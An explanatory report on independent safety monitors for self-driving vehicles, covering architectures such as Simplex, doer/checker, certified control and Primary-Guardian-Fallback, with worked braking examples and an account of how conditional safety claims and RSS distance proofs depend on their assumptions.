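# Separate Safety Monitors in Self-Driving Vehicles and the Testing of Conditional Safety Claims

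## What a separate safety subsystem does and what a conditional claim says

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, without relying on a human driver, within stated limits. Those limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. A driverless taxi's ODD might be certain city streets, below a certain speed, in any weather except heavy snow.

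Many self-driving vehicles have a safety monitor in addition to the main driving system. The main system steers, accelerates and brakes in ordinary traffic. Much of it usually consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The safety monitor is a separate, usually smaller subsystem that checks the main system's plans or watches the surroundings for an approaching collision. It can brake, veto a plan or hand over to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping in lane. The arrangement is older than self-driving cars. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) cite its use in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants.

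Anyone who builds, buys or licenses a self-driving vehicle with a separate safety monitor needs to know how engineers design the monitor, whether it lowers the crash rate, and how far repeated development and testing can support a claim of the form "the vehicle is safe if certain conditions hold".

### One braking event

The most familiar safety monitor is automatic emergency braking, which backs up a human driver. It is standard on almost all light vehicles, according to the head of the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA* in November 2026. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes how it works. Sensors measure the distance to an object ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a collision may be imminent, the system warns the driver.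 It then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how one such system works. SMIRK is a demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If that time is below four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, because detections in unfamiliar kinds of images are unreliable. Hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. SMIRK sends the brake signal only if the detection passes both checks.

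In an invented example, a self-driving car with no human driver is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, when a pedestrian steps into the road 28 metres ahead. The main driving system relies on cameras, and its neural network mistakes the pedestrian for part of a parked van, so it plans to carry on. The monitor has its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It detects the pedestrian at 28 metres, two seconds from collision at the current speed, and brakes. The car covers 7 metres in the half second before the brakes take effect and another 14 metres while slowing at 7 metres per second squared, so it stops with 7 metres to spare. If the lidar had detected the pedestrian only at 15 metres, the car would have hit them at about 33 km/h.

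The separate lidar matters because, if both systems depended on the same camera, glare could blind them both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The same monitor can also brake for a drifting plastic bag. Borg and colleagues treated this "ghost braking" as a separate hazard from missing a pedestrian. They judged missing a pedestrian to be more severe but easier to control, since the human driver can still brake. They thought the driver has almost no chance to act against ghost braking. In a driverless car, there is no driver to correct either mistake.

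### Coverage, false interventions and the crash rate

A hazardous situation is one that would end in a crash if the main driving system acted alone. Coverage is the share of hazardous situations in which the monitor prevents the crash. A false intervention is an action the monitor takes when none was needed. Researchers must decide what counts as "needed". In the simulations for *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) counted any alarm more than two seconds before a collision as false, because at their car's top speed of 50 km/h two seconds was enough time to detect the hazard and stop.

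These quantities combine into the basic equation:

crash rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage) + false-intervention rate × chance that a false intervention causes a crash

The first term comes from Terrosi and colleagues and covers the hazardous situations that the monitor fails to resolve. The second term counts the crashes that the monitor causes, typically when hard braking surprises the driver behind.

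Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when no part has broken. The standard treats unintended emergency braking as such a hazard and splits the path from braking to harm into conditional probabilities: that someone is exposed, that the situation is then beyond control, and that the result is severe enough to count. If another vehicle is following closely in one out of five false interventions, and its driver fails to stop in one out of twenty such cases, then one false intervention in a hundred causes a crash.

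The table uses that figure. All its numbers are invented, and all the counts are per million miles.

| Vehicle | Hazardous situations | Coverage | False interventions | Crashes not prevented | Crashes caused by the monitor | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | – | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Less sensitive monitor | 10 | 80% | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| More sensitive monitor | 10 | 90% | 300 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
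| Better main driving system, no monitor | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Better main driving system, less sensitive monitor | 1 | 80% | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Better main driving system, more sensitive monitor | 1 | 90% | 300 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |

With the poorer main driving system, the more sensitive monitor prevents nine crashes but causes three, which cancels a third of its benefit. Despite its higher coverage, it leaves the vehicle worse off than the less sensitive monitor does. With the better main driving system, it does net harm, tripling the crash rate, because hazardous situations are rarer but plastic bags are as common as before. False interventions may even become more common as the driving improves. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a main driving system could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor didn't brake.

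According to *Safe Perception* (2022), a monitor that misses few objects will typically raise many false alarms. The design it proposes aims to miss fewer than 0.2% of objects while keeping false alarms below 2%. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor on both sides, as a "safety gain" and an "availability cost". Engineers disagree about how much false alarms matter. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) classes phantom objects as a comfort problem rather than a safety-critical one. That may be fair on an empty road, but it is hard to reconcile with complaints, described by Land Line, that emergency braking with no obstacle present sometimes brought certain Freightliner trucks to a complete stop in their lane.

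The equation also ignores the severity of a crash. It counts a scrape the same as a death, so it does not count the benefit of cutting the impact speed from 50 to 33 km/h, as the monitor did. Terrosi and colleagues identify severity as a topic for further study.

### Why engineers want the monitor to be simple

Traditional software verification depends on an analyst being able to work out what a program will do from its design and source code. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that this fails for a neural network because the design determines how the network learns, but what it learns depends on the training. A monitor that compares a measured distance with a braking distance is simple enough that engineers can read all of it, test it at its limits and perhaps prove things about it. If the monitor is trustworthy, the vehicle's safety depends less on the large learned part.

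Terrosi and colleagues call the hope that a separate monitor will save test miles illusory, because the monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations it resolves, can change whenever the main driving system changes. The hoped-for saving comes from estimating the hazard rate and the coverage separately. For example, if the main driving system gets into a hazardous situation once in 100,000 miles and the monitor resolves 99% of them, there is one crash in ten million miles. Seeing even a handful of crashes would take many tens of millions of miles, whereas a few million miles would give a decent estimate of the hazard rate, and engineers could estimate coverage from simulated hazards.

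A monitor that is simpler than the system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors, as *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* notes. Some tasks may not allow a simple monitor at all. Bloomfield and colleagues want designers to ask whether they can define a region of behaviour that is safe, still useful, and easier to check than the learned system itself, and then whether the vehicle can detect in time that it is leaving that region.

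### Conditional safety claims

A conditional safety claim states that a safety property holds provided that named assumptions are true. Such claims form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the notation that Bloomfield and colleagues use, arguments connect claims to evidence, and a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. The draft of a companion UN text also required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

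The conditions come in several types, and one claim often carries more than one of them.

A coverage figure is a conditional claim. "The monitor prevents 80% of crashes" means that when a hazardous situation arises, the monitor prevents 80% of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. The figure does not measure how often hazardous situations arise.

Other claims depend on what other road users do. The US standard for emergency braking, reproduced in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes a test in which the car ahead slows down. The vehicle under test must not hit it if both start at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres apart, and the leading car brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). Most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road.

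SMIRK is an extreme case of a safety claim conditional on the ODD. Borg and colleagues argued that it was safe on single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. They kept the ODD this small so that they could finish a complete safety case, which still included 34 pieces of evidence.

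SMIRK also shows how a safety claim can depend on correct sensing. Its developers required the camera software to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, but only for objects that the radar has already reported as less than four seconds from collision. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the software never examines the camera image and the 93% requirement does not apply. Such a condition can be easy to miss when it appears in a subordinate clause. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a sample claim that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians "which are visible for at least one second", a condition that may exclude a child who runs out from between parked cars.

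A claim can hold for only one software version. Terrosi and colleagues argue that every change to the main driving system invalidates the old estimate of the monitor's coverage, since the new version may run into different kinds of problems. Developers who often retrain their networks will therefore have many estimates for software no longer on the road.

The last type concerns what an attacker can do. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so Borg and colleagues left them out of SMIRK's safety case. Researchers who do consider attackers tend to limit what the attacker can do. A common result for image-recognising networks is that the answer stays the same if nobody alters the image by more than a small mathematical distance. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that this supports any claim about a vehicle's safety, because an attacker can simply cover the stop sign.

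### From a conditional claim to a claim about the road

None of these statements gives a crash rate until somebody also shows how often the conditions hold. Betschinske and colleagues take the step with a short formula from ISO 21448:

rate of failure = chance of failure given the trigger × how often the trigger occurs

Suppose a car fails to brake for one in a thousand pedestrians who step out in front of it. In a suburb where a pedestrian steps out once every 10,000 miles, the car fails once every ten million miles. In a city centre where a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 miles, it fails once every million miles. The conditional claim is the same in both places, but the risk per mile is ten times higher in the city centre.

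Both factors need evidence, and their uncertainties add up. If testers establish each with 97.5% confidence, they can have at least 95% confidence in the product. The frequency of the trigger depends on the car as well as the road. Betschinske and colleagues relay a warning that an automated vehicle influences the situations it encounters. A car that slows down beside parked vans will have fewer pedestrians appear two seconds ahead of it than one that does not. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) therefore traces the chain of probabilities from the harm back to the conditions that trigger the behaviour.

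A developer also needs to report the crash rate for miles on which the conditions fail. If a vehicle crashes once per million miles in clear weather and 40 times per million in fog, and 5% of its miles are in fog, its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, or 2.95 crashes per million miles. Fog accounts for about two thirds of those crashes. A developer who reported only the clear-weather rate would be giving a true figure that is about a third of the overall rate.

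The US braking standard shows the gap between test conditions and real crashes. Its tests of braking for a car ahead take place in daylight, on a dry and even surface, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. According to NHTSA, only about 51% of fatal rear-end crashes involving light vehicles happen in daylight, so the lighting condition alone excludes nearly half of them. The brakes may work just as well at night, but passing the daytime test is no evidence that they do. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that it did so because current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in the agency's tests, which gives some reason to doubt that the brakes work as well at night.

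## How safety monitors are designed

A safety monitor's coverage and false interventions depend on its switching rule, the condition under which it takes control from the main driving system. Published designs differ in the information the rule uses and in how much software must work correctly for it to be reliable. Many build on Simplex, a general pattern for control systems that Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, has long promoted.

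### Simplex

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or alter any item. When it finishes, a short piece of verified code checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

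A driving command is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a two-degree turn of the wheel is correct. But software can work out what state the command would leave the vehicle in and whether a simple controller could still handle it from there. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might put the system in a state the simple controller couldn't handle, and to accept every other command without proof that it is correct.

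Simplex therefore runs two controllers side by side. The high-performance controller normally drives and may contain neural networks. The high-assurance controller is simpler, and engineers build it with conservative, well-understood methods. They define a safe region of states (positions, speeds and so on) that break none of the system's limits. Inside it they find a smaller recovery region of states from which the high-assurance controller can always take over and stay within the safe region. Control switches to the high-assurance controller at the edge of the recovery region. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of lecture slides on Sha's work, explains that switching at the edge of the safe region would be too late, just as a driver who brakes right before a wall still hits it.

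With the braking figures from the earlier pedestrian example (half a second before the brakes take effect, then 7 metres per second squared), a car travelling at v metres per second needs this much room:

stopping distance = 0.5 × v + v² / 14

The car needs 21 metres to stop at 14 metres per second and 70 metres at 28. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it is inside the recovery region at the lower speed but outside it at the higher one, even though it has not yet hit anything. The monitor must also allow for the time between checks. In the design of Yang, Islam and colleagues, the switching logic samples the state at each time step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car at 14 metres per second travels another 1.4 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch while the car is still at least 22.4 metres from the wall.

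For systems with more variables, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, like an energy, that falls while the high-assurance controller is running. A common form is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x lists how far each variable is from its target and P is a matrix of weights. If V(x) is no greater than some limit c at the moment of the switch, it never exceeds c afterwards, so the system stays in the region where V(x) ≤ c. This region is an ellipsoid, and designers look for the largest one that fits inside the safe region. For lane keeping, the variables might be the distance from the lane centre and the sideways speed. A car half a metre off centre could be inside the ellipse if it is drifting back, but outside it if it is moving outwards.

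A backup controller that eventually brings the car back to the lane centre may still be unsafe, because the car could hit a lorry alongside before it gets there. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing the backup controller set no deadline for correcting the course.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its second controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within conditions that the older control laws can handle. Engineers then have to show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have assumed.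 They don't have to prove that the complex controller is correct.

Simplex works less well for a car because of perception, the software that turns raw sensor data into statements such as "pedestrian, 28 metres ahead". *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) notes that Simplex duplicates only the controller, so both controllers rely on the same perception software. If that software misses the pedestrian, the car appears to be well inside the recovery region and Simplex does not switch controllers. Perception Simplex, a later design, extends the pattern to obstacle detection. Simplex also assumes that designers can work out the recovery region in advance, which *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls a "closed world assumption". Working it out is difficult for a car because nobody knows what other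 drivers will do next.

### Doer/checker

In a doer/checker design, also known as commander/monitor, the checker processes its own information about the road and can block the doer's plans. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a version for self-driving cars. The commander, the main driving system, detects objects, calculates the free space around them and plans a path through it. The monitor processes sensor data separately, with simpler software, and calculates its own free space. A small checking unit then compares the commander's path with the monitor's free space. It passes the path to the steering and brakes only if the whole path lies inside that space. Otherwise, the car switches to a backup system.

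Because the monitor is simpler, its map of the surroundings is often coarser. Suppose it outlines a parked lorry half a metre too wide. The commander plans to pass the lorry with 40 centimetres to spare, which is safe, but the checker rejects the path because it crosses the monitor's outline. Mehmed and colleagues propose sending the monitor's free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that both systems have marked as free. A correct commander's plans should then pass the check. An error in the monitor can't add space to the commander's map, since the overlap of two areas is never larger than either. The method makes the ride somewhat less comfortable. In their illustration, the car has to move to the leftmost lane because the combined map shows the other three as occupied. The method doesn't address the opposite error, in which the monitor approves an unsafe path.

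A monitor can safely withhold a plan from a machine that stands still when it receives no commands, but a car at motorway speed needs another plan to follow, so engineers add a fallback. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, an industry working group found that the most suitable designs for highly automated driving share this doer/checker/fallback pattern, and that keeping the subsystems sufficiently independent is a key challenge.

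*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to arrange the three parts in a motorway vehicle. In the channel-wise version, the main driving system and the fallback both produce plans continuously, and one monitor checks both. Two identical decision units use the main system's plan by default and switch to the fallback's if the monitor rejects it. The units also send a copy of each plan back to the monitor, which exposes a fault in which the main system gives the monitor a safe plan and the decision units a different one.

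In the layer-wise version, the main driving system and the fallback each have their own monitor. If the main system's monitor stops working, the fallback can still make a supervised stop. The channel-wise version has only one monitor, so if it stops working, neither plan has approval and the car has to carry out a braking manoeuvre stored in advance.

### Supervisor channels

Törngren and colleagues, at the KTH institute of technology in Stockholm, proposed a supervisor, a second subsystem that can itself drive the vehicle for a short time. It has its own highly reliable sensors and simpler versions of perception and planning. One part monitors the main driving system for critical errors and determines when the supervisor should take over. Another part continuously plans safety manoeuvres, so that one is ready when the switch happens.

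The supervisor applies two sets of conditions. The internal conditions concern the health of the main system. They include its error messages and any mismatch between the path it planned and the path the car is following. The external conditions concern the traffic. The supervisor estimates the risk over the next few seconds and compares it with a maximum:

estimated risk over the next Δt seconds < R_max

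Crossing the maximum does not always trigger a takeover. If another driver has caused the danger, the main driving system is supposed to respond with its own safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over only if that manoeuvre doesn't happen or if an internal condition fails during it. The main system can also monitor the supervisor through a regular "live signal" that the supervisor sends. If the signal stops, the main system brings the car to a safe state because it no longer has a backup.

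This division of labour is clear for broken hardware and software bugs. It is least clear when nothing has broken but the neural network misreads the scene, as in the earlier pedestrian example. Törngren and colleagues left open which channel should be responsible for such errors. They reasoned that simpler, more defensive perception might catch some of them but could also create new hazards through false alarms.

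AD-EYE, a related design, separates supervision from driving more strictly. Drago and colleagues describe one unit that uses simplified perception to maintain a "permissive envelope", the limits within which the main driving system may operate. If the main system exceeds these limits, a separate unit stops the car along a path that engineers validated beforehand.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues, at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, first considered giving their monitor its own simplified perception but concluded that it wouldn't work. They wanted a monitor small enough to verify, with few false interventions and good coverage across ordinary conditions. These aims conflict in snow, for example. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so the lidar detects some points close to the car even on an empty road. A monitor that brakes when 10% of the points are close would miss a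 motorcycle that takes up less than 10% of the view. If the threshold were low enough to catch the motorcycle, the monitor might brake for the snow. An algorithm that tells snow from motorcycles could solve the problem, but it would make the monitor complex and hard to verify.

In certified control, the main driving system does the difficult work and must give the monitor evidence that its plan is safe. The monitor only checks the evidence, much as Sha's short program checks that a list is in order. The evidence is a certificate containing the proposed action, some of the sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the positions of the lane markings. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to include but can't make any up.

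The group's most complete example is a certificate for carrying on straight ahead. The main system first removes lidar points that have unusually few neighbours, since these are probably snowflakes. It arranges the remaining points in horizontal rows and adds the height of each row, the edges of the lane and the car's stopping distance. The monitor then makes three checks:

- Distance: no point is closer than the stopping distance.
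- Spread: the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from the bottom of the checked area to the top.
- Density: no gap between neighbouring points is wider or taller than a set maximum.

Each reflection shows that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. If the gaps between points are at most 10 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres tall, an obstacle both wider and taller than that would have blocked at least one line, so no such obstacle can be standing within the stopping distance. If the main system misclassifies a real obstacle as snow and removes its points, this leaves a hole in the certificate and the density check fails.

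The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear apart from the confetti. When the researchers altered the main system so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't provide a coverage figure or a rate of false interventions.

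The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the main system that filtered the snow and built the certificate, hence the claim that the main system needed almost 70 times as much code. Two general-purpose software libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, and the other 98 are the group's own certificate code. Counting the libraries is still fair in one respect, because an error in a library could also cause a crash if safety depended on it. The difference would be much larger if the main system included a neural network, as it would in a real car.

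Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that a slightly different version of the monitor's code, with the same function, carries out the checks correctly. They used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to confirm that, for arrays of up to 100 points, the checks rule out an obstacle of the stated size. *Certified Control*, an earlier paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues on the same project, reports that each of the sixteen rows of their lidar produces thousands of points per scan. The group also built certificates for lane markings but had not verified the code that checks them.

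The proof doesn't cover the sensors, the brakes or the low-level control software, and the car still depends on them. The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole or a low obstacle lying across the road. Low obstacles become a bigger problem at higher speeds because the angle between lidar rows is fixed. If the rows are one degree apart, the gaps between them are about 37 centimetres tall at 21 metres but 1.2 metres at 70 metres. A faster car has to check the road further ahead, where the monitor can rule out only larger obstacles.

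Certified control also adds a new kind of false intervention. If a bug prevents the main system from producing a good certificate, the monitor stops a car that was driving safely. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, though they admit this is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

### Primary-Guardian-Fallback

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, starts from a different problem, which is how to combine three subsystems that disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, two votes out of three decide. For the position of the lane, there may be no majority. In Mobileye's example, one system proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on. Averaging the answers wouldn't help either, because if one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right,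 the average goes through it.

In the presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, give the three systems different functions. The Primary and the Fallback each predict where the lane is. The Guardian only checks whether the Primary's prediction is valid. The car follows the Primary's prediction if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's prediction otherwise.

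For a yes-or-no decision, the Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and the radar agree on whether to brake, they form a majority and the car follows the camera. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must match one of them and so completes a majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that the rule also keeps the low error rate of majority voting for other kinds of decision, if the three systems fail independently.

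Drago and colleagues describe another way to vote on plans, using three complete driving systems. The voter accepts a plan if at least two of the three plans are similar enough. If all three differ, it rejects them all and triggers a stored stopping manoeuvre. This can happen without a fault, because the three systems run different software and may each produce a different but sensible plan. Mobileye's rule always selects a plan, but it does not check the Fallback. In the channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design, the monitor can reject both plans.

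### Which sensors and which checks

Monitor designs differ in what they share with the main driving system. Separate sensors protect against a dirty camera or a failed lidar, but they add cost and can produce conflicting results. Törngren and colleagues gave their supervisor additional sensors. Mobileye divides its perception by sensor type, with one subsystem using only cameras and another using radar and lidar. The monitor in certified control relies on the main system's sensors. If the lidar misses a wall and reports a clear road, its signature is still valid and the certificate passes. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could have its own sensor and use the certificate to determine where to look.

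Separate sensors don't remove every common-cause failure, since fog can affect a camera and a lidar together. Separately written programs can also share an error if, for example, both teams have the same mistaken idea of how cyclists behave.

Engineers must also decide whether to write the checks by hand or train them. Hand-written checks suit questions of geometry, such as whether a path stays inside an area. Törngren and colleagues preferred them for the supervisor because predictable, transparent behaviour makes safety easier to demonstrate. No one has a compact rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so a monitor that must do this will probably contain a neural network and lose much of the advantage of simplicity. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, combines trained and hand-written checks. Certified control avoids the choice by leaving recognition to the main system,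 but this works only if the evidence can be put in a form that a simple program can check. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for driving systems that consist of a single neural network from camera to steering wheel.

A monitor can check the car's plan, the situation on the road, or both. Checking the plan lets the monitor act before the car does anything dangerous, but this works only if the car follows the plan, which it may fail to do if its brakes are weak, for example. Automatic emergency braking checks the road and needs no plan, so it can respond whatever the cause of the danger, but it may respond too late for the car to stop in the room available. The KTH supervisor checks both the plan and the road, and also compares the planned path with the actual one.

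### When to intervene: a van cuts in

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a motorway. A van 25 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second, starts to move into the car's lane. The main driving system wrongly predicts that the van will stay in its own lane, so it plans to keep the car at the same speed. The brakes work as in the earlier examples. The gap the car needs depends on what the monitor assumes about the van.

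| Assumption about the van | Gap needed to avoid a crash | Latest moment to brake |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its speed | 4.3 m | About 4 seconds after it starts to move over |
| It may brake as hard as the car can | 28.6 m | Before it moves over |
| It is a stationary obstacle | 57.1 m | Before it moves over |

The first example uses the doer/checker design. The monitor assumes the van will keep its speed, and the main system submits plans for the next three seconds. The monitor approves the first plan because the car would still be 10 metres behind the van after three seconds. Two seconds later the gap is 15 metres. The new plan would end at the van's rear bumper, so the monitor vetoes it and the fallback system brakes the car. The car closes another 2.5 metres before the brakes take effect and 1.8 metres while it slows to the van's speed, which leaves a gap of 10.7 metres. If the van's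 driver had braked hard at the moment of the veto, the car would have hit the van with a speed difference of about 31 km/h.

A monitor that allowed for hard braking by the van would have intervened as soon as the van began to move over. Even then, the gap would have been 3.6 metres too short to guarantee safety. The van's merge took the car out of its recovery region, which no switching rule could have prevented. Such a monitor would also brake whenever another vehicle merged at a similar distance, although most of those vehicles never brake hard.

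The certificate for driving straight ahead requires the lane to be clear for the full stopping distance of 57 metres. If the main system includes the lidar points from the van, the distance check fails. If it leaves them out because it has assigned the van to the next lane, the certificate has a hole at its edge, and the spread check fails once the van is far enough over the line. Either way, the monitor intervenes about two seconds earlier than the checker did, despite the main system's mistaken prediction.

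The same rule would reject a certificate whenever any vehicle was within 57 metres, even one moving at the same speed. At 25 metres per second, 57 metres is a following time of 2.3 seconds, so the car could hardly use a busy motorway. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding criteria from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for safe distances between moving vehicles. The certificate would then have to prove the van's speed as well as its position. That probably means combining readings from successive moments, whereas their monitor checks each certificate separately.

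### Who decides, and when stopping is dangerous

If the unit that switches to the fallback fails, a good monitor and a good fallback are both useless. Drago and colleagues describe four designs, all of which use two identical copies of this unit, and they want it to be simple enough to verify fully. In Mehmed and colleagues' design, the checking unit is itself the gate, and they assume that it will send nothing if it breaks. A voter that compares three driving systems is just as simple, but if two of the systems have gone silent, it accepts the third system's commands even if they are dangerous.

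After the switch, the fallback usually stops the vehicle. Törngren and colleagues warn that simply stopping can be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. To reach the hard shoulder, a car must detect the traffic beside it, plan a lane change and carry it out, so the fallback needs perception and planning too. The more places the fallback can safely reach, the more it resembles a second main driving system, with the same verification problem. Restricting the ODD can help. For example, a shuttle that never exceeds 25 km/h on a private road can stop in its lane almost anywhere.

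Several of the designs have more than one level of response. In the channel-wise design and in AD-EYE, if the fallback fails while the main driving system still works, the main system brings the car to a controlled stop, since it would have no backup if it continued. If the main system fails, the fallback makes the stop using current sensor data. The car carries out a stored manoeuvre, such as steady braking, only when neither system is available. Drago and colleagues give this manoeuvre a probability of success rather than assuming that it always ends safely. A stored manoeuvre can't react to a vehicle that moves into the car's path after the manoeuvre has begun.

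## What mathematical proofs establish, and under which assumptions

A proof about a monitored vehicle shows that a certain kind of crash is impossible as long as assumptions fixed in advance hold. These can include how other vehicles brake. When a van cut in ahead of a car, for example, the gap the car needed ranged from 4.3 to 57.1 metres, depending on the braking assumed for the van. A proof is the strictest form of conditional safety claim because it allows no exceptions while its assumptions hold. If they fail, it gives no information about the vehicle's safety, including its crash rate.

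### A following distance with a proof

The best-known proofs concern Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's rules for safe distances. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper expresses this duty as five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and then states them mathematically.

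Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates the minimum gap a car needs to avoid hitting the car ahead if that car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The calculation also assumes that the car behind is accelerating at its maximum rate when this happens, keeps doing so until it responds, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared and brakes at no less than 4. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8.

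- While responding, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
- While braking, it covers another 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
- The car ahead covers 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops.

The car behind therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. In general:

minimum gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_ahead)

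Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b_own is its guaranteed braking, and b_ahead is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The table shows what happens if the car keeps its 40.4 metres but one assumption is wrong, with everything else at its assumed worst.

| What is really the case | Gap needed | Outcome with a gap of 40.4 m |
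|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 40.4 m | Stops just behind the car ahead |
| Own braking is only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | Hits it at 38 km/h |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | Hits it at 23 km/h |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | Hits it at 41 km/h |

A wet road could cause the weaker braking. The calculation would still be correct, but it would no longer describe this car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. The last row is relevant there because any network delay adds to the response time.

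A developer could protect against hard braking by assuming that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. In the extreme case, the car assumes that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the gap it must keep grows to 65.4 metres, or more than three seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the limits, which would define what a human or robotic driver may assume about others.

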